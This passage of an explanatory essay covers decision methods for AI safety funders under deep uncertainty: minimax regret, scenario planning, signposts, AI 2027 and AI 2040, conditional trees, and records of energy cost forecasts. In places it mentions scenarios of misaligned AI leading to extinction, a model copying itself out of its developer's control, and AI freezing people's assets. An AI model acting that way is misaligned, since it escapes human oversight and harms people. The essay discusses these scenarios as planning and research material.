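Planners can also *satisfice* by setting a minimum acceptable value *T* and choosing the grant for which *V*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *T* in the most scenarios. If *T* is 5, the testing organisation is chosen because it meets the minimum in three scenarios and the other grants do so in two each. If *T* is 3, security is chosen because it meets the minimum in all four. The method doesn't determine *T*, so the foundation has to choose it.

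A more cautious rule is *maximin*, which means choosing the grant whose worst result is best. Here that is security, which does at least 3 units of good in every scenario.

Minimax regret has the odd property that adding an option the planner won't choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a fourth grant to the foundation, for an endowed institute that would do 20 units of good if AI comes late and slowly and none otherwise. The best result in that scenario is now 20 instead of 14, so the testing organisation's regret there rises from 6 to 12. The maximum regret for doctoral places is still 9, which is now the smallest. The foundation would therefore switch from the testing organisation to doctoral places because of an institute it has no intention of funding. Planners who use the rule have to be careful about which options they include.

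Regret is also useful for comparing rates of spending. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who spent slowly, at 4% of capital a year, would achieve about 72% of what was possible with a medium problem and a 2030 median, but more than 98% with a hard problem and a 2050 median. A robust planner would want to see the same comparison for a faster rate before choosing it, since it might do badly where the slow one does well.

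### Using scenarios for AI

A water agency can build on established models of rivers, aquifers and pipes, but no comparable model connects an AI safety grant to its effects on the world. The AI Futures Model covers only part of that chain, from research inputs to AI capabilities. Most scenario planning for AI therefore relies on a few scenarios and human judgement. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, proposes instead using software to generate thousands of scenarios, along with policies that can cope with nearly all of them.

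In April 2024, Convergence Analysis described *AI Clarity*, a research programme to collect scenarios from the AI safety literature, identify the factors that make them differ, such as timelines, takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe, and evaluate strategies across combinations of these factors. The researchers gave most attention to AI arriving within ten years, because society would have little time to prepare.

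Without a computer model, there are quickly too many combinations to examine. Convergence Analysis gives the example of the researchers Hua and Belfield, who studied whether European competition law would still work under different kinds of AI development. Their factors could be combined in 486 ways, so they mostly examined one factor at a time. But the water agency's plan would have passed that kind of test, because none of its three problems was enough on its own to make it fail.

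Governments have also started to use AI scenarios. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office gives no likelihoods. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies in each scenario. Similarly, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes the OECD's AI scenarios for 2030 as plausible futures that cannot be assigned probabilities.

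In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools". They compare AGI with a war over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on the odds. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and for which the country is unprepared. A forecast can help them see that early AGI meets these criteria. But an official cannot learn from a forecast of a 20% chance whether a particular policy would change that chance, so the researchers also want forecasters to estimate what would happen under different policies.

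Sarma and colleagues add that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is plausible for defence but less so for a safety budget. Security that a company installs in a hurry in 2027 may be useful for years, but spending on it won't train the researchers who would be most valuable if AI arrived in 2045. In the invented table, security is the best grant in the hardest scenario and the worst in both late scenarios.

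An AI company can choose safety research that would be useful whether powerful AI arrives soon or later. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are highly uncertain about timelines but think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They want an "anytime" approach, with safety measures that the company could put in place quickly if it had to. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit into the way companies already train and run models. Other research might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether it would be ready in time.

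This approach is robust to the date and, to some extent, to the speed of takeoff, because Shah and colleagues allow for automated research producing very rapid progress. But they assume that capabilities will not make large jumps when computing power and research effort increase gradually. That assumption lets them test their methods on each generation of models before relying on those methods for the next. If AI went in one step from today's chatbots to replacing all human work, they think the company would very likely have missed some major problem. So a funder who relied on this approach for protection against an early arrival would still be betting that progress comes in steps small enough to learn from.

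### Resilience instead of estimated risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more sceptical about AI but reach a similar conclusion about policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that governments should not base policy on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the composition of the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no similar past cases or precise models, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also unknown how much good or harm a given policy would do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting who can build powerful AI might even make a catastrophe more likely.

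Their argument is stronger for the risk of catastrophe than for timelines. Forecasters of timelines can at least extend trends in computing power, investment and performance, some of which Sarma and colleagues consider informative. But a safety funder needs to know both when AI will arrive and what a grant would achieve, and the evidence on what a grant would achieve is about as thin as the two sceptics say.

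Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means acting now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong later. They call several kinds of resilience policy "no regret" because they would help whatever AI turns out to be like, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and research on risks. LawAI, which studies law and AI, makes a related case for "optionality". It argues that governments should build abilities that would be useful in many scenarios if transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, nobody knows what form it will take and governments will have to oversee it somehow.

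A policy labeled "no regret" can still have regret in the sense used by the decision rules. A whistleblower law may help in every scenario and still have high regret in one where the same effort, spent elsewhere, would have prevented the theft of a dangerous model. The label is a reason to think a policy will do some good, but a funder with a fixed budget also needs to know what else they could do with the money.

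Some policies help in one future and do harm in another. Openly releasing AI models, so that anyone can run and modify them, would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and don't think compromise will resolve it. They would pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. This approach is hard to defend on robustness alone, because nobody can recall a model once it is public. It makes more sense given their view that catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, but that view is a judgement about likelihood.

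They also expect AI to spread slowly, which would leave time to build resilience. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. If the project's forecasters are right, many of these measures may come too late. Slow governments are a problem on either view. In a May 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

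### Adaptive plans and signposts

The water agency avoided about 90 of its 120 failures just by agreeing to check and correct its plan, without doing anything different at the start. An *adaptive plan* sets out what to do now, what to watch, and what to change if a signpost appears. For example, a foundation might pay for doctoral places now, hold back part of its budget, and agree to spend that part on laboratory security once AI does half of all AI research. Sarma and colleagues name a similar threshold, more than 50% of research substantially automated, as a reason to revise plans that assume long timelines.

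The foundation does not have to predict when it will pass the signpost, which is useful if forecasts change as much as they did in 2026, but it needs enough time to act afterwards. The water agency could check its figures every five years because aquifers change slowly. If takeoff is fast, AI might go from doing half of AI research to doing all of it within months, and it would then be much too late to start a five-year testing organisation. Sarma and colleagues warn that even yearly reviews would be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, more as financial traders do than as technology forecasters usually do.

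AI companies already use signposts of a sort. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each named dangerous capabilities that would oblige them to add safeguards or hold back a model. These triggers mostly concern what happens inside one company, and don't set out who should do what if, for example, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself.

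Mengesha proposes a public register to fill this gap. A government body would publish a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each, at what threshold and with what resources. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. People who disagree about how likely a crisis is could still tell each other how they would respond. Nobody has tried this for AI, and Mengesha expects companies to resist because firm thresholds limit their flexibility.

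Signposts are also hard to set well. People stop taking a signpost seriously if it is triggered too easily, but harm can build up while they wait for one that is triggered too late. Test scores go out of date quickly as signposts, though they may seem convenient. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the human experts' 90%. A funder who had chosen expert-level MMLU scores as a signpost in 2020 would have seen AI nearly reach it within three years, and would then have had to decide whether this showed expert ability or only skill at that kind of test.

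Past experience gives reason to doubt that institutions will act on signposts. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests meant to last for years and found a mass market very quickly, yet none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. They recommend explicit triggers for reassessment but warn against treating the indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people dispute what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances.

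These recommendations are in some tension, since a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore. However, none of the milestones listed was a signpost in the strict sense, because no government had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam. A foundation's board can make such a promise more easily than a legislature can. It could decide now that funding for long projects will need a new vote once the signpost is reached, so that continuing as before would also require a decision.

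### Hidden probabilities

Critics argue that scenario planning still depends on probabilities, and that leaving them unstated makes them harder to check. When the Government Office for Science built the first version of its scenarios, it discarded combinations it found implausible, which is a judgement about likelihood. Counting the scenarios in which a policy works also involves such a judgement. In two of the office's five current scenarios AI progress slows, in two it continues, and in one it takes off. A department that chose the policy that worked in the most scenarios would give a slowdown twice the weight of a takeoff, though the office never said a slowdown was twice as likely. The water agency had the same problem when it compared plans by how many of the 200 cases each one failed.

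Rules that focus on the worst case have a different weakness, which is that they ignore how likely it is. Suppose the foundation adds a fifth scenario to its table, in which thieves will steal a model and kill millions of people unless the foundation has paid for laboratory security. It scores security at 1,000 in this scenario and the other grants at zero. Minimax regret now favours security, whether the chance of such a theft is one in ten or one in a billion. In an expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-billion chance would add a millionth of a unit to the value of security, too little to matter in practice. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The money has other uses, including reducing harms that AI is already causing.

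Advocates of scenario planning accept part of this. In the comments on *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a supporter of these methods concedes that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary and that "hyper-unrealistic worst cases" would do more harm than good, but adds that scenarios can be selected systematically. Convergence Analysis concedes more. It would ideally find a strategy that works in every scenario, but it expects most strategies to work in only some, so planners would have to decide which scenarios are likelier.

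Planners can leave the probabilities until the end, when they need far fewer of them. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what one would have to believe to reject one option and choose another. They did this for a law that Congress passed after the attacks of 2001, which committed the federal government to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress was considering whether to renew the law and wanted to know whether it would save taxpayers money. The answer depended on whether a future Congress would compensate people without insurance, which nobody could predict. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that a future Congress would pay them nothing, and concluded that the law would cost money.

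RAND ran a model thousands of times with different values for 17 uncertainties. Only two had much effect on the result: the probability of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. The law saved money over a very wide range of both. The two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation. Members of Congress only had to decide whether they believed that Congress would leave uninsured owners without help after a huge attack, not how probable each level of compensation was. Many people found it unrealistic that Congress would refuse to help. Congress renewed the law, though RAND's own account is the only evidence here that the analysis influenced the vote.

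The foundation can do the same with its original four scenarios. Security does 8 units more good than the testing organisation if AI comes early and takes off fast, and 3 to 5 units less in the other scenarios. The testing organisation is therefore the better choice if the chance of an early, fast takeoff is below 27%, and security is better if it is above 38%, regardless of how the remaining probability is split among the other scenarios. Asking the same question also deals with the absurd worst case, because the theft would have to be much more likely than one in a billion to affect the decision.

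If one trustee puts the chance of an early, fast takeoff at 5% and the other at 20%, both can prefer the testing organisation to security without settling their disagreement. If the second trustee's estimate is 50%, they will have to argue about the forecast, but only about whether the chance is above or below roughly a third.

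## The case for one detailed scenario, or for scenarios with odds attached

Two trustees who disagree about whether an early, fast takeoff has more than a one-in-three chance may make little progress by comparing estimates. They could instead write a scenario forecast like *AI 2027*, describing month by month how such a takeoff would happen, and see where the story stops making sense. Or they could estimate the odds of earlier events that would make the takeoff more or less likely, which would let them attach probabilities to their scenarios and revise those probabilities as news comes in.

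### Writing *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal news site, that each part was the team's best guess at the most likely continuation of what came before.

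In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research in 2027. Its newest system makes research 50 times as fast, but nobody is sure it has the goals its makers intended, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues its work and humanity dies out. The team then wrote a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. That ending is still not very hopeful, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

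Research automation arrives on the same date in both endings. A funder who knew only that date would not see how much depends on what one company does with a system it doesn't trust while a competitor is catching up. Grants that could affect that decision, such as those for better tests for hidden goals, look more valuable to someone who has read the story than to someone who has read a forecast.

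AI 2027 was updated in November 2025 with a note reminding readers that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year, not their median. Building a scenario from the most likely outcome at each step tends to produce an early date. Suppose AI has to get through five stages, each with an independent 80% chance of staying on schedule. A writer who picks the likelier outcome every time will write a story with no delays, but the chance of no delays is only 33% (0.8⁵).

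The same arithmetic applies to every other detail. If a story contains ten events, each with an 80% chance given what came before, the chance of all ten is about 11%. The authors accept that their story is one of many possible futures, and compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They think it is worth attempting because writing the whole story makes them notice questions and connections they had missed, and because other people can check concrete predictions later. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), credits the story with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026.

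Noticing a missed question is useful even if the story never comes true. A story with a 1% chance of happening can still contain a problem that would turn up in half of all futures. But the planner can't learn from the story alone which of its problems are that common, so she has to work that out separately.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project has turned this way of finding problems into a test for policies, which Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo explain in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025). Under this test, someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interest.

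Their best example comes from drafting their next scenario, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify that both sides were complying, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and they say this changed which policies they now prioritise. They could not have found the problem from a forecast of when superhuman coders will arrive. The scenario also gives a funder a different deadline, since verification technology has to be ready before the pause rather than before the most dangerous AI.

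Turner and Kokotajlo also apply the test to making AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control of its system, or stop and let its Chinese rival take the lead. The threat of a lawsuit does little to help with that choice. Supporters of liability could reply that it is meant for other harms, or as one part of a larger package, and Turner and Kokotajlo accept this. For a smaller measure, they suggest finding a scenario in which it matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the main story to produce it.

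The same exercise would help with the five-year testing organisation. Suppose it opens in time, and in 2032 its staff find that a new model can help people make biological weapons. If no law or contract obliges the company to wait, and a rival is two months behind, the company may well release the model anyway. The organisation's 60% chance of being ready in time doesn't account for this risk, so the foundation might want to spend part of the grant on getting companies to agree in advance to act on the results.

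A policy that passes the test may still be a bad one. Turner and Kokotajlo compare the scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The blueprint helps the client reject unrealistic plans, but it is no reason to award the contract. They also warn that just adding concrete detail can make writers more confident while they gloss over the parts they still don't understand.

### A scenario built around a policy

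In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the scenario it had been drafting. Subtitled "Plan A", it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". It starts from a world much like that of *AI 2027*, in which companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if nobody slowed them down. The authors assume that the American government then makes good choices, while China and everyone else still follow their own interests, even against the United States. The two countries agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. They pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI is at about the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

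Working through what would happen if the deal collapsed showed that a failed slowdown could cause a faster takeoff than no slowdown at all, because countries would go on building data centres during the slowdown. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. On that guess, if the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year without a deal, it could take about five weeks if the deal collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold. The proposed safeguard is for the countries to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down.

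Kokotajlo may already regret the order of events in the story. Almost nothing important happens before the deal with China, but he told Lawfare that serious US regulation should probably come first, since it would make a deal easier to reach. A funder who agreed would have reason to spend more on American law now and less on preparing for negotiations.

Critics found other gaps that the authors had not noticed while working out the details. The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in great detail how to make AI chip use visible to governments but has no procedures for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that, by the project's own assessment, core work on verification has not started or is not on track. But Alexander writes that the technology would take only one or two years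 to prepare. These disagreements are specific enough for a funder to investigate, and they would be hard to have about a proposal that just said the two countries should cooperate.

A scenario with a year in its title, from people famous for forecasting, is also easy to mistake for a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. The 2030 date is also partly a choice. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wants its scenarios to have different default dates because it is uncertain about timelines. The date matches the median of his co-author Thomas Larsen but is later than Kokotajlo expects. Qualifications like these are hard to put into a story. Turner and Kokotajlo say it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so they recommend footnotes and supplements, which a busy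 official may never read.

Turner and Kokotajlo think the biggest risk may be anchoring too much on one scenario. Brookings (2020) also warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to stick to their first estimate of a risk. People also tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. Turner and Kokotajlo propose writing many scenarios and favouring policies that would work in several of them.

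Writing a detailed scenario takes a lot of time. *AI 2040* took most of the AI Futures Project team's time for a year, and the alternatives to Plan A got much less attention. In a discussion with readers on LessWrong, a team member said that Plan S, which would shut down the development of more advanced AI, "might even be better than Plan A", but also that the smaller scenarios were less detailed and trailed off without a definite outcome. So readers can examine Plan A closely but have only a sketch of a plan that may be better. Turner and Kokotajlo say that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. A foundation with limited time would probably learn more from ten one-page scenarios than from one long one.

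### Breaking scenarios into questions

Even with ten short stories, the trustees would not know how likely an early, fast takeoff is. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose a way to get odds without giving up scenarios. In a forecasting tournament for American intelligence, the best forecasters on a team led by Tetlock scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to secret information. But even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away. Scenarios reach much further ahead, but they can differ so widely that nobody knows which to act on. The four scenarios in one RAND study of China in 2050 ranged from triumph to collapse.

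Scoblic and Tetlock suggest writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, with answers that would show whether the world is heading toward it. For "Triumphant China", they would ask whether China would control a particular Taiwan-held island at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. Each question has to be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant.

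Planners can learn little about 2050 from the answer to one question, but if the odds on all the questions move in the same direction, they may need to change their strategy. The questions should be varied, so that a single unimportant event does not mislead them. Some questions should have possible answers that would count against the scenario, because people who have imagined a future tend to see signs of it everywhere.

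Unlike waiting for a signpost, this lets planners act when the odds of an event rise, before it happens. But questions precise enough to settle are usually small. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that tournament questions "have to be micro" and proposed using clusters of questions to address larger issues. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, later launched a pilot project called Foretell to do this for technology and security.

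### The odds before and after a signpost

The foundation can use the same idea to choose between laboratory security and the testing organisation. Suppose the trustees choose one signpost, that AI does more than half of the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2027, and give it a 30% chance. They think the chance of an early, fast takeoff is 60% if this happens and 10% if it doesn't. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 possible futures, the trustees expect the following.

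| | Early, fast takeoff | Any other scenario | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost seen | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Signpost not seen | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The overall chance of an early, fast takeoff is therefore 25%. The general formula, which Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) use in *CruxBench*, is:

*p* = *q* · *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *p*₀

Here *p* is the overall chance of the takeoff, *q* is the chance of the signpost, *p*₁ is the chance of the takeoff if the signpost appears, and *p*₀ is the chance if it doesn't. The formula can also be used to check estimates for contradictions. If a trustee puts the chance of the takeoff at 25% now and at 60% if the signpost appears, their estimate has to be below 25% if it doesn't appear.

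At 25%, the chance is below the 27% threshold from the foundation's original four scenarios, so the trustees should prefer the testing organisation. If the signpost appears, the chance rises well above 38% and they should switch to security. If they can wait until the end of 2027, and the other three scenarios are always equally likely, waiting raises the expected good from 6.5 units to 7.5. The extra unit is the value of information, and waiting is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than one unit of good.

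The calculation assumes that security will still work if the foundation buys it after seeing the signpost. If buying that late meant security did 6 units of good in an early, fast takeoff instead of 10, waiting would add only 0.3 units. A signpost that appears shortly before a fast takeoff may be nearly useless to a funder, even if it is very good evidence.

The trustees could also act before the signpost appears. If good forecasters raised their estimate of its chance from 30% to 60% and nothing else changed, the overall chance of an early, fast takeoff would rise to 40%, enough for the trustees to favour security straight away.

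### Conditional trees

In practice, it is hard to find a signpost that would change anyone's estimate as much as the one in this example. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to search for such signposts. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of earlier events that would make a final outcome more or less likely, with an estimate of how much each event would change the chance of that outcome. In their illustration, learning that someone has been vaccinated halves the chance of infection, and then learning that the person has been exposed to the disease multiplies it by 3.5. A 10% chance would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

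The outcome in their study was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for events that had at least a 10% chance of occurring and would significantly change their estimates of that risk. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds either way. A question scores well only if the event is reasonably likely and would make a real difference to the forecast. One high-scoring question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would restrict people's lives on a large scale, for example through asset freezes affecting at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

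Among questions about events up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But the forecasters expected even the best popular question to remove only 0.3% of their uncertainty about extinction, and the best interview question only about 6%. There were only eight forecasters, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. Nobody will know whether they change their minds as they predicted until the events happen or the deadlines pass.

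The study also found weak evidence that the two groups want different signposts. Superforecasters, who were more sceptical of the risk, tended to prefer questions about concrete harm from AI. The experts cared more about AI's abilities and whether developers had aligned it. Trustees who disagree may each need a different signpost, since an event that would persuade one might not persuade another.

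Interviewing experts and writing dozens of questions is a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to propose informative questions about 293 events on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. They measured how much the market's odds moved once each proposed question had an answer. Even the leading models they tried, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. More capable models did better, so newer ones may be more helpful.

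Both groups of researchers call their measure "value of information", but it measures how much people's beliefs change rather than how much their decisions improve. A question that could move the trustees' estimate from 5% to 20% might score well without affecting their choice between security and testing, because testing is the better choice at both probabilities. A question that could move their estimate from 25% to 40% would be more useful.

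A detailed story can also help somebody think of the right question for forecasters. After reading about the pause between the United States and China, a foundation could ask whether, by the end of 2028, inspectors will be able to tell if a data centre is secretly training a new model, and how much an extra $100 million would improve the odds. If forecasters said 20% without the money and 50% with it, the trustees would have a specific grant to compare with spending on security and testing.

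## How forecasts and scenarios fared for other fast-moving technologies

Trustees who use forecasts to compare grants need some reason to trust the figures. Few long-range forecasts about AI are old enough to check, but people have been making forecasts and writing scenarios about the cost of solar panels and the future of energy for decades. Both methods can be tested by checking whether the range they gave contained what happened. A forecaster's 90% ranges should do so about nine times in ten. Scenario planners don't promise this, but someone who tests grants against a set of scenarios is relying on at least one of them to resemble the real future.

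### Technological progress as a random walk

Suppose solar panels usually get about 10% cheaper each year, and then one year they get 25% cheaper. If costs followed a fixed trend line with temporary noise, the next few years would be disappointing, because prices would drift back to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the extra progress as permanent, so that the next forecast starts from the new, lower price. In their model the logarithm of cost follows a *random walk with drift*:

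*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*. The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and *n*ₜ is a random shock whose typical size is *K*. The forecast for *τ* years ahead is the latest value plus *τ* times the average past yearly change, and it requires no knowledge of how the technology works.

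The model also gives the size of the error to expect. If the forecaster has *m* past yearly changes to learn from, the average squared error is:

*K*² · (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) · (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the drift, an error that the forecast repeats every year. This term shrinks as the record gets longer, and is larger than the first term when the forecast horizon is longer than the record. The fraction in the middle accounts for *K* also being an estimate, and is close to 1 for long records.

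In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, with a mean (the drift) of −0.10 and a standard deviation (*K*) of 0.15. The forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The average squared error is 0.15² × 32/30 × (17 + 17²/33), or about 0.62, and its square root is 0.79. An error of 0.79 in the logarithm is a factor of e^0.79, or 2.2, in the cost, so the forecast is $0.15 give or take a factor of 2.2, or about $0.07 to $0.33.

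The same formula shows what a shorter record would have cost the forecaster, if the drift and *K* had come out the same.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | With 10 | With 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 17 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, beer and many chemicals. They made more than 6,000 forecasts from past years, each using only the previous five yearly changes, for horizons of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, and longer records reduced them. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. After correcting for this, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would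 cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, compared with less than 2% under the simple formula.

This is an impressive record for such a crude method, though the choice of technologies makes it look a little better than it was. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity. They used each technology's whole record to decide, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Even among the technologies they kept, progress at the longer horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

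Forecasters can extrapolate from production as well as from time. Under *Wright's law*, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with simple extrapolation over time close behind. The two are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, but only Wright's law predicts faster progress if a government suddenly pays for far more of something.

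### Experts against trend lines

New technologies often have no long record of costs, so analysts ask experts to estimate future costs instead. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested expert estimates and four kinds of extrapolation against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to make hydrogen. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead.

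The extrapolations were more accurate than the experts' forecasts. Their 5%–95% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods' median forecasts were too high for five of the six, because progress was faster than either the experts or the historical trend suggested. The six technologies are related, so one change in energy policy could have made most of the forecasts wrong together. Meng's team therefore warned against concluding that models generally beat experts, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

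Wind power experts greatly underestimated how far costs would fall. In a 2015 survey, they gave a low estimate of future costs and thought there was only a 10% chance that costs would fall that far. Actual costs were below that estimate within about five years, according to Berkeley Lab, the American laboratory that ran the survey. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that when experts were surveyed again in 2020, they expected costs in 2050 to be half of what they had predicted five years earlier. Extrapolating the long-term trend would also have worked poorly, because onshore wind costs had been falling two to four times as fast, for each doubling of capacity, as their long-term average.

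Overconfidence seems to be a large part of the experts' problem. Meng and colleagues found that experts still generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the models did, even though experts' past ranges had missed more often. One remedy is to ask experts about something they can judge better. Sievert and colleagues asked them how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised, then used past data to turn the answers into rates of cost reduction. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that when they checked this method against real costs for solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with what had happened.

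Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied a version of Wright's law with error ranges to solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers. They forecast from many past dates and found that most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the record was short and erratic, but their ranges were suitably wide. Each forecast used the amount of production that actually followed, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have forecast costs without already knowing how much the world would build.

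### How energy scenarios missed solar power

Climate policy relies on large economic models that produce scenarios for energy use and its costs. Way's team collected all 2,905 available projections, by nine modelling groups, of how fast the cost of building solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The actual decline was 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline reduces a cost of $100 to $77, a 6% decline reduces it to $54, and a 15% decline reduces it to $20.

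The official models of solar costs all missed because they shared assumptions. In these models, cheaper solar panels lead to more building, and more building makes the panels cheaper. Left unchecked, this loop can produce absurd rates of installation, so the modellers limited how fast solar could grow and set floors below which its cost could not fall. Nobody had good evidence for where to put these limits and floors, and real costs repeatedly fell below the floors. Way and colleagues report that a simple Wright's law forecast published in 2010, with no floor, came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of the official models.

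The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. Its main scenario projected that yearly installations would stay flat at their latest level. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised the starting point each year to match the latest figures, then projected another flat line.

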